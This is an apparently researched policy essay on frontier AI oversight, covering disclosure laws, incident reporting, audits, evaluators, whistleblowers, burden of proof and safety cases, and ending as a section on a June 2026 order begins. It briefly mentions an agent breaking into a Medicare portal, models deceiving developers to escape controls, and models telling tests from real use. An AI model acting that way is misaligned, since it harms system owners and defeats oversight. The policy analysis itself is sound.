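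The advocacy group preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, because that version required reasonable safety protocols. The March 2026 amendment replaced that text with language very close to California's law. Companies must now describe "in detail" how they handle the risks, but the Act no longer requires them to handle those risks reasonably.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. The laws also ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An official would struggle to enforce this ban without seeing the unredacted text. METR had access to unredacted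 text when it checked Anthropic's claims about the speed of its research.

Officials see much more under the EU Code. A company must give the European AI Office its model report by the time it releases the model, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include the results of relevant tests and at least five random samples of what the model did in each.

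Five samples can show an official what a test looks like, but they are rarely enough to reveal a problem. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including one such run. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the rule's value depends on whether the office has staff with time to read them.

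The Code also addresses the worry that compulsory disclosure discourages testing. It requires signatories to test their models with methods that are at least state of the art, so a company cannot protect its reputation by avoiding tests. The state laws require companies to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities but let them choose the tests.

The European public sees less than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Officials have good reason to see more than the public, since attackers might learn where to look from a full report on the flaw-finding model. But fewer people can then spot mistakes, and the public has to rely on the AI Office because independent researchers cannot correct reports they have not seen.

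The chairs doubted that the office was ready for this. They praised its staff but said that there were too few of them, that they were constantly working to urgent deadlines, and that nobody was assigned to follow the frontier of AI development. They supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. The American states face a similar problem. California and Illinois send the reports to their emergency-management agencies, while New York is creating an office in its financial regulator and charging large developers for its costs.

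### Incident reports

All three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. The definition includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage is one in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

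This definition is so narrow that it excludes the events that matter most to a regulator trying to learn about a danger before it causes serious harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the flaw-finding model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, but the breach probably did not qualify, because nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI.

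The EU Code's definition is broader. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must update the report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and include any related pattern of near misses it has found. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, 24 days before its email. However, the report would have gone to EU officials, who would have had to pass it on to the Australian government.

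All these time limits start only when a company learns of an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot put off reporting until it has finished investigating.

A company may still stay silent because a report could be used against it. Suppose reporting an incident would cost $50 million in lost sales, and the state has a one-in-five chance of discovering the incident anyway. The expected fine for hiding it would exceed the cost of reporting only if the fine were more than $250 million. The state penalties are far smaller, although a company would also face lawsuits and bad publicity if the concealment were discovered.

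Legislators have tried to make reporting less risky for companies by keeping the reports confidential. The states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The EU Code adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But in Illinois the reports go to the attorney general, the official who can sue the company, and none of the three state laws gives a company immunity for what it reports. Immunity would encourage candour, but it could also let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting promptly.

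Developers disagree with the states about some of these terms. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for federal law published in June, would give companies 15 days to report an incident, much longer than New York allows. But it would count any theft of a covered model's weights as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Combining Anthropic's rule on theft with New York's deadline would be better than either proposal alone.

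### Outside audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, along with anything else the auditor reasonably needs. The company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions.

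The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state, so the auditor sees more than the government does. The audit checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. The audit would be most useful against a company that quietly breaks strong promises, since a reader of the published framework could not detect the breach.

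The company chooses and pays its auditor. SB 315 forbids either to have a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year. Anthropic uses the term "evaluator shopping" in its proposals for a related danger, that companies will look for the least demanding evaluator. If five auditors each had an independent 30% chance of approving a company that deserves to fail, and the state assigned one at random, the company would have a 30% chance of passing. If the company could find out in advance how each would judge it, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would approve it.

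Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. An industry fund could pay the evaluators so that none depends on a single developer. Anthropic would also have evaluators go well beyond checking compliance, by publishing their own assessments of the risk and saying whether the company's redactions were appropriate. These safeguards are sensible, and it counts in their favour that a company proposed them for itself. But Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the work.

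Federal policy now relies on outside auditors too. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments named after the Trump administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies must choose their auditors before the standards are settled. The Accord could still bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

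### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report and that an auditor who visits once a year might not know to ask about.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff from the evaluator METR had received access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic gave up the veto over reports that it had kept for METR's August review, but it can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

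Redactions can hide important findings, as they did in METR's November review. But evaluators can at least tell readers that something was redacted and whether the redacted material changed their view.

OpenAI made agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using several assessors makes it harder for one friendly organisation to shape the public's view. But an assessor who sees only part of the company's work may be unable to judge the overall risk.

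Developers have more control over METR and the other assessors than banks have over bank examiners. A bank examiner works for the government, and a bank that dislikes the findings cannot send the examiner away. The assessors have access only because developers agree to it. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften it, even if nobody asks or threatens them. METR declines fees, but access may matter more to it than the money would.

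A law could reduce this dependence by giving evaluators rights. Under the EU Code, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators over what they publish, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. However, the company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. The Code would help outsiders test the flaw-finding model, but it would not give them access to the company's internal records, such as the logs of how people had used the model.

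### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company hides from its auditors. SB 53 and SB 315 forbid developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update the person who made a report each month on what the company has done about it. The company's directors see these reports every quarter, except for any director accused in the report.

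California makes it easier for an employee to win in court. The employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway. This is fair because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. SB 315 contains no such rule, and the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section at all.

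SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an engineer on another team who reported a violation of the law, but SB 53 would not protect that engineer for reporting a danger that was legal. SB 53 does not mention contractors, although those who used Anthropic's models with the biological filters off might well have noticed something worth reporting. Anthropic's proposals would extend protection to contractors. The two state laws protect reports to officials and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

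Europe has a different gap because the Code lists non-retaliation as one indicator of a healthy "risk culture" rather than as a rule. The Code's chairs thought existing legal protection for AI whistleblowers was inadequate and recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated, anonymous channel for them.

Whistleblowers are most valuable when a company knows about a danger and conceals it. They can disclose evidence like Brown & Williamson's memo on nicotine. They help much less when the company has not tested for the danger, because employees then have no results to report.

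### Subpoenas and other demands

A government that already suspects a problem can demand a developer's evidence. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies reportedly received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

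Subpoenas can compel companies to hand over internal messages and drafts that they would not put in a published framework, and can compel executives to answer questions. But the FTC is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which works better against a company that exaggerates its safeguards than against one that openly admits its model is dangerous. An investigation also begins with a suspicion, so it is a poor way to discover a danger unknown outside the company.

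The investigation may also lead companies to disclose less in future. If publishing an incident tends to bring a subpoena, cautious lawyers will recommend publishing less. The FTC could limit this effect by focusing on companies that hid or misdescribed incidents and by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

The European Commission can obtain evidence without relying on consumer law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare. A company that fails to provide requested information properly can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules. These powers allow the Commission's AI Office to check a model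 report against the evidence behind it. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois give no official comparable authority.

### Whether disclosure is a cheap first step

Supporters of disclosure rules argue that the rules are worth having whatever one believes about the risk, because they give evidence to people who expect a catastrophe, while people who expect none lose little. Radical optionality depends heavily on this argument. Publishing frameworks does seem to be a small burden, since the largest developers were doing so before any law required it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such rules, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

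Costs rise if every state asks for something different, and Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. The three existing laws reduce this problem because they share most of their wording. They also let companies meet some or all of their duties by following equivalent federal rules that the state recognises. Illinois will accept federal rules only if they require comparable audits.

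Critics reply that disclosure produces paperwork and lets politicians postpone stronger rules. The paperwork complaint is convincing when nobody checks the published frameworks, but much less so when outsiders see the underlying evidence, as METR did at Anthropic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended "trust but verify", with legal protection for outside evaluators. SB 53 included the disclosure and whistleblower parts but required no outside verification, so it is the law most open to this criticism.

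A disclosure law's effect on later rules could matter far more than the cost of complying with it. If the probability of the attack is 10%, the $3 billion rule that would prevent 30% of a $200 billion loss is worth $3 billion more than it costs. If passing a $10 million disclosure law made legislators 5 percentage points less likely to adopt that rule, the expected loss would be $150 million, or 15 times the law's cost. Society would gain the same amount if the evidence the law produced made them 5 points more likely to adopt the rule.

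Illinois required audits only nine months after California settled for disclosure in SB 53. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but by June 2026 it was arguing that transparency alone was not enough. New York moved the other way, replacing its stricter text with one modelled on California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that Congress would do something similar nationally. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would prevent states from acting on what the disclosures revealed.

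Starting with disclosure has little downside only if governments can require more later. Anthropic proposes that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only with a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic recommends. The amended RAISE Act adds another useful safeguard by letting New York's new office consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. The office can then ask for information that officials need if the first reports omit it.

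## Who has to prove safety or danger

A regulator may be unable to tell whether the flaw-finding model is too dangerous to sell, even after seeing the company's evidence. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the risk is too high to allow sales, and so a 60% chance that it is acceptable. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the company can sell the model whichever side has the burden of proof. The result changes only if the company must meet a stricter standard, such as 90% confidence that the risk is acceptable. Shifting the burden of proof may therefore matter less than the choices that go with it, such as how strict the standard is.

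There are five such choices. The law decides who must produce evidence, which lawyers call the burden of production, and who must persuade the decision-maker, which they call the burden of persuasion. It also sets the standard of proof, names the decision-maker, and fixes the default while the question is open. Existing laws combine these in very different ways:

| Law | Who produces evidence | Who must persuade | Standard | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
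|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Company | Company | Adequate tests of safety | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Sale allowed after 60 days unless the FDA objects |
| US drugs, 1962 | Company | Company | Safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | FDA | No sale until approval |
| New US chemicals, 1976 | Company, but only what it already has | Agency | The chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Production allowed after 90 days unless the EPA acts |
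| EU chemicals, 2006 | Company | Company to register, authorities to restrict | A complete file of data | European Chemicals Agency for registration | No sale without registration |
| US workplace chemicals | Agency | Agency | More likely than not a significant risk | Agency, then the courts | Exposure continues |
| Large AI models in the EU | Developer | Developer | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | European Commission | Sale allowed, with extra safety duties |
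| Negligence lawsuit | Injured person | Injured person | More likely than not | Court | Sale continues |

### Drugs and chemicals

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a drug could reach patients before the FDA had finished reviewing it.

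Automatic approval nearly put thalidomide on the American market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held it back from 1960 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required companies to show that their drugs worked. The 1938 law already covered safety, so ending automatic approval addressed the thalidomide problem more directly than requiring proof of effectiveness did.

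When the FDA applied the 1962 law's effectiveness standard to drugs that had gone on sale since 1938, it found roughly 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Companies had sold them for years because nobody had to produce evidence that they worked. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers pointed out that the decline had begun earlier.

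For industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the regulator. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA and hand over the data it had, but it did not have to run any tests. To order tests, the EPA usually had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without tests. A company that knew little about its chemical was therefore less likely to be required to test it.

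The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. Asbestos was among the best-documented dangers, so the EPA had little hope of meeting the same burden of proof for chemicals that nobody had studied.

Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH, is headed "No data, no market". A company generally may not make or sell a substance in the EU until it has registered it, and the more it produces, the more data it must supply. A company can register a hazardous substance if it supplies the data and explains how to handle the substance safely, although the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance tells companies that they must prove their chemicals pose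 no hazard. Once a substance is registered, authorities that want to restrict it generally have to make the case themselves.

REACH thus shifts the burden of producing evidence much more than the burden of persuasion. But it has not guaranteed that the evidence is good. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, cites complaints from enforcement agencies about a "persistent problem" with the quality of the safety data sheets that suppliers give their customers.

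Congress moved partway towards the European approach in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding about the risk of each new chemical before production starts. It can order tests more easily, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. It still bears the burden of proof for chemicals already in use, but it has deadlines for reviewing the most worrying ones. In 2024 it banned the last type of asbestos that American companies still used, 35 years after its first attempt.

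### Lead and benzene

Two American court cases tested how much an agency must show when it bears the burden of proof. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Lead is toxic in high concentrations, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and nobody could trace the lead in a person's blood to its source. The law let the EPA regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that the EPA therefore had to prove that lead from petrol alone caused actual harm.

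In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted five to four to reject the argument that danger requires actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes damage. The court also rejected the manufacturer Ethyl's argument that harm at least had to be probable, because "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can also be a danger. The threshold formula is based on this reasoning.

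Another section of the same Act required an actual "adverse effect" before the EPA could list a pollutant. Wright thought this reasonable because listing a pollutant triggered a long series of compulsory measures in every state. Congress had asked for firmer evidence where the rule would be more disruptive.

The judges deferred to the EPA on the science and asked only whether its decision had a rational basis, which made the agency's burden of proof much lighter. Better evidence came after the rule. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners put less lead in petrol, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. This decline isolated the effect of petrol better than any study of existing exposure could have.

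In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) new workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had cut the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, so it never established how dangerous 10 parts per million was. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk.

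The 50% standard applies to whether a significant risk exists, not to whether harm will occur, so the risk itself can be small. Stevens thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. Under this standard, a regulator who could show that the flaw-finding model probably creates a 10% chance of a major attack would not have to show that an attack was likely. Stevens also said OSHA did not have to wait for deaths, and could lean towards caution where reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

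OSHA might have passed this test with its opponents' figures, but it had refused to rely on any estimate. According to industry testimony, benzene caused at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is up to one worker in 2,000, or half of Stevens's one in a thousand. The same figures would also have helped the industry argue that the rule was not worth the money, because its recurring costs of $34 million a year came to at least $100 million for each death prevented. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*. OSHA adopted the 1 part per million limit again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk, after its earlier failure of proof had delayed the limit by nine years.

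Stevens wrote that OSHA could gather evidence by requiring medical tests for workers exposed to less than the legal limit, and use the results to check whether the limit was low enough. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a similar approach for cottonseed mills. The government found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower dust limits there, but medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was.

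### The presumption in the EU AI Act

A presumption lets regulators infer a fact that is hard to establish from one that is easy to check, until somebody shows that the inference is wrong. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

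According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notification can come before training ends because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, a company has to allocate computing power well in advance and so knows early how much a model will use. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model is still classified as presenting systemic risks.

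Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the Commission will consider how far the training exceeded the threshold, along with anything else that affects the model's capabilities. A developer just over the threshold therefore has a better chance of avoiding designation than one far above it. Below the threshold, it is up to the Commission to designate a model, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and must give new reasons.

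This burden is fairly mild, because a developer that fails to rebut the presumption can still sell its model but has to assess and reduce the risks. A mistaken presumption therefore leads to some unnecessary testing, whereas a mistaken refusal under drug law keeps a useful product from patients. Like other thresholds on computing power, the presumption would miss a model that needed little of it to become very good at finding software flaws. The Commission would have to learn about such a model some other way.

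### Leaving proof until after the harm

A government can also require no proof in advance and let injured people sue. Under the negligence rule, a hospital that lost its computers in a cyberattack would have to show that the developer of the model the attackers used had been careless and that this caused the loss. Under strict liability the hospital would not have to show carelessness, but courts reserve that rule mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008). The cause could be hard to prove under either rule, since the developer could argue that the attackers would have succeeded with another model.

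The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* favours a similar approach. Like Thierer, it would rely on existing laws, and it would adopt new rules only for failures demonstrated in practice. Its main precedent is a 2004 law on private spaceflight, which for years kept the US aviation regulator from setting safety rules for passengers unless there was a serious incident. Operators had to warn passengers in writing and obtain their consent.

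Space tourism is a weaker precedent for frontier AI than it looks, because the law relaxed control only over the danger to tourists, who choose their risk. The regulator kept its power to license launches and protect the public. Most of what people fear from frontier AI is more like the danger to the public. Hospital patients, for example, would have no say in the release of a hacking tool.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when liability is enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compared it with regulation on four points:

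1. whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
2. whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
3. whether victims might fail to sue
4. how much each system costs to run

The second and third points appear in the formula at the centre of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm. Society wants the company to minimise x + p(x)h. But if the company has assets of y and victims sue with probability q, it will instead minimise

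x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose a model could do $200 billion of harm, its developer has assets of $50 billion, and there is an even chance of a successful lawsuit. The developer will treat the harm as if it were $25 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to society but only $250 million to the developer, so the developer will not buy it. Courts could in principle make up for missing lawsuits by doubling the damages, but a company with $50 billion cannot pay $400 billion.

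The other two points can favour liability. A lawsuit costs nothing until someone is hurt, although Shavell reports estimates that each dollar a victim receives costs a dollar or more to deliver. Companies also tend to know more than regulators about the risks they create. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell companies apart, so it sets one standard for all. If one developer's model could do $20 billion of harm and another's could do $200 billion, a standard designed for the average would be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. If each developer must produce evidence about its own model, the regulator can set different requirements for each, which reduces this disadvantage.

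Shavell concluded that combining safety standards with liability is generally best, and that the standards can then be somewhat lower because liability gives companies a reason to exceed them. The exception is when lawsuits provide so little incentive that they add nothing, which may be nearly true of the largest AI disasters. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds liability reasonably well suited to harms from products such as consumer robots and self-driving vehicles, but weak for governing the development of frontier models.

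People on each side of this debate sometimes start from the fact that AI's behavior in use is unpredictable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules made in advance cannot anticipate this behavior, so governments need liability as well. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI, argues that because of this unpredictability, liability is unlikely to make developers take full account of the risk. Both are right about the limits of the other side's preferred method, which is another reason to combine advance rules with liability.

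Compulsory insurance could partly fix a weakness of liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums charge a company for its expected losses each year, even if it could never pay for the disaster itself. The government has to require the insurance because a company gains nothing by insuring against debts that bankruptcy would cancel. The developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its model was safe. The insurer would have money at stake but few past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium.

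Companies may also gain from proving safety early. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful innovation. A company may be more willing to develop a product if meeting an official standard reduces or eliminates the damages it would owe. A government that offered AI developers this protection would need confidence in its standard, because victims could go uncompensated if the standard proved too weak.

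### Giving the burden to whoever can get the evidence most cheaply

Those who want developers to bear the burden often point out that developers have the evidence. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. If nobody produces evidence, the default settles the question.
2. A party that loses when evidence is missing has a reason to produce it.
3. Society gets more evidence for its money if that party is the one that can obtain it most cheaply.
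4. For an AI model, that party is the developer.
5. Somebody else can check what the developer produces.
6. The developer should therefore have to produce the evidence.

The second premise depends on whether a company may proceed without evidence. American chemical companies had easy access to their products after 1976, but they could start production without test results, so access alone produced little test data. A duty to produce evidence needs a consequence for failing to meet it, but that can be a delay or an extra restriction rather than a ban.

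The fourth premise is only partly true. The developer holds most of the evidence about its model, but the police know more about criminals, and hospitals know more about their own defences. It would make sense for the developer to produce evidence about the model and its safeguards, and for the government to produce evidence about likely attackers and targets. The law should also name the responsible party in advance. Otherwise, each could claim that the other was better placed to find out, and neither might produce any evidence. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that making whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply responsible for it may not work well when either of two parties could prevent it.

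The fifth premise is the most doubtful in practice because the developer also has the strongest motive to present its evidence favourably. The FDA deals with this by examining companies' trial data itself. An AI regulator would need comparable staff and access. The EU's AI Office lacked these when the chairs of its safety code described it.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only a burden of production. It does not show that the developer should also bear the burden of persuasion, or how strong its proof would have to be, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The difference matters most when nobody can get the evidence. No developer can run a trial to learn what criminals would do with a model that is not yet on sale, so ordering one to produce the results would achieve nothing. The outcome would then depend on the burden of persuasion and the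 default.

### Whether anyone can prove that a model is safe

A common objection to requiring proof of safety is that developers cannot provide it. A developer could test an AI model a million times without proving that it will never help an attacker, so a law that requires this proof seems to amount to a ban.

Regulators seldom use "safe" to mean free of risk. If they did, requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban. Justice Stevens wrote in the benzene case that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call it unsafe to drive a car or breathe city air. The FDA approves cancer drugs that it knows will seriously harm some patients. A developer can offer evidence that a risk is below a stated level. For example, if a safeguard blocks all of 300 randomly chosen attacks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. This assumes that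 the 300 attacks resemble what real attackers would try, which is harder to show.

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear power stations need one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that developers might have to submit one before a large training run, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Regulators could later require their approval before training, and decide separately on release based on independent tests. The pre-training case would consist largely of predictions, since the model would not exist yet. Belfield still wants it because a dangerous model can do damage or be stolen before testing is finished.

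A developer might make a safety case for selling the flaw-finding model to vetted customers, claiming that the chance of a major criminal attack with the model is below 1% a year. It estimates a 10% chance that criminals will take over a customer's account, a 20% chance that they will then get past the model's safeguards, and a 25% chance that the company's monitoring will then fail to stop them in time. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, so the claim seems to hold.

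A reviewer might object that criminals skilled enough to steal the account are more likely to succeed at the later steps. If their chances at those steps are 60% and 50%, the overall chance is 3% and the claim fails. The numbers are uncertain either way, but setting out the steps lets the reviewer see which assumption to challenge and the developer see which safeguard to improve, which a general assurance that the model is safe would not.

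Safety cases do not fully answer the objection. They cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and test results are less reliable when a model can tell a test from real use. The standard of proof also matters. METR agreed with Anthropic's low rating of the risk in August but did not find the company's report convincing. If a law had required a convincing case before release, Anthropic might have had to withhold models that METR thought probably posed little risk. That could be a sensible precaution or an expensive false alarm, depending on how bad the failure would be.

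Models that change after approval create another difficulty. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the FDA designed its approval process for medical devices around fixed products such as pacemakers, so a significant change needs a new submission. The FDA now lets makers of AI devices describe in advance what changes they plan and how they will test them. A safety case for a frontier model could cover routine updates in the same way, but this would work less well for a new capability that the developer did not expect.

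### The burden on small developers

The other main objection is that proving safety costs a small company about the same as a large one. If a safety case costs $10 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but doubles the cost of one that took $10 million. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that such fixed costs keep small firms out of a market, and critics of licensing and compulsory testing share this concern.

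Belfield replies that only five to ten companies can afford frontier training, and that a threshold on computing power would exempt everyone else. He assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power, and accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if it did not. DeepSeek's cheap model is some evidence against that assumption. If small companies can build models that can take over hospital networks, exempting them would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the danger to a hospital does not depend on the developer's size.

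A better approach would be to make safety cheaper to prove. Since 1984, American makers of generic drugs have been able to rely on the original manufacturer's trials if they show that their product is equivalent. A small developer that adapts another company's AI model could similarly rely on the original safety case for whatever it has not changed. It would still have to test its changes, which might matter most, since further training can remove a model's safeguards. The government could run those tests itself or pay for them.

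The amount of proof could also depend on how widely the developer wants to distribute the model, much as REACH requires more data when a company produces more of a substance. A small developer could begin with a few vetted customers on modest evidence, then use what it learned from them to support a wider release. A developer that publishes its model's weights could not expand access in stages this way, so it would need the full safety case at the start.

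## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government faced much the same decision as the regulator of the flaw-finding model, and made it in about a day. It had only just chosen to rely on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking skill. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed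 an earlier signing over fears for American competitiveness and cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it was not due until 1 August. Anthropic released its next models on 9 June.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview, had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. The public could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests and answers and blocked dangerous hacking tasks. To leave a margin for error, they also blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

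### The order of 12 June

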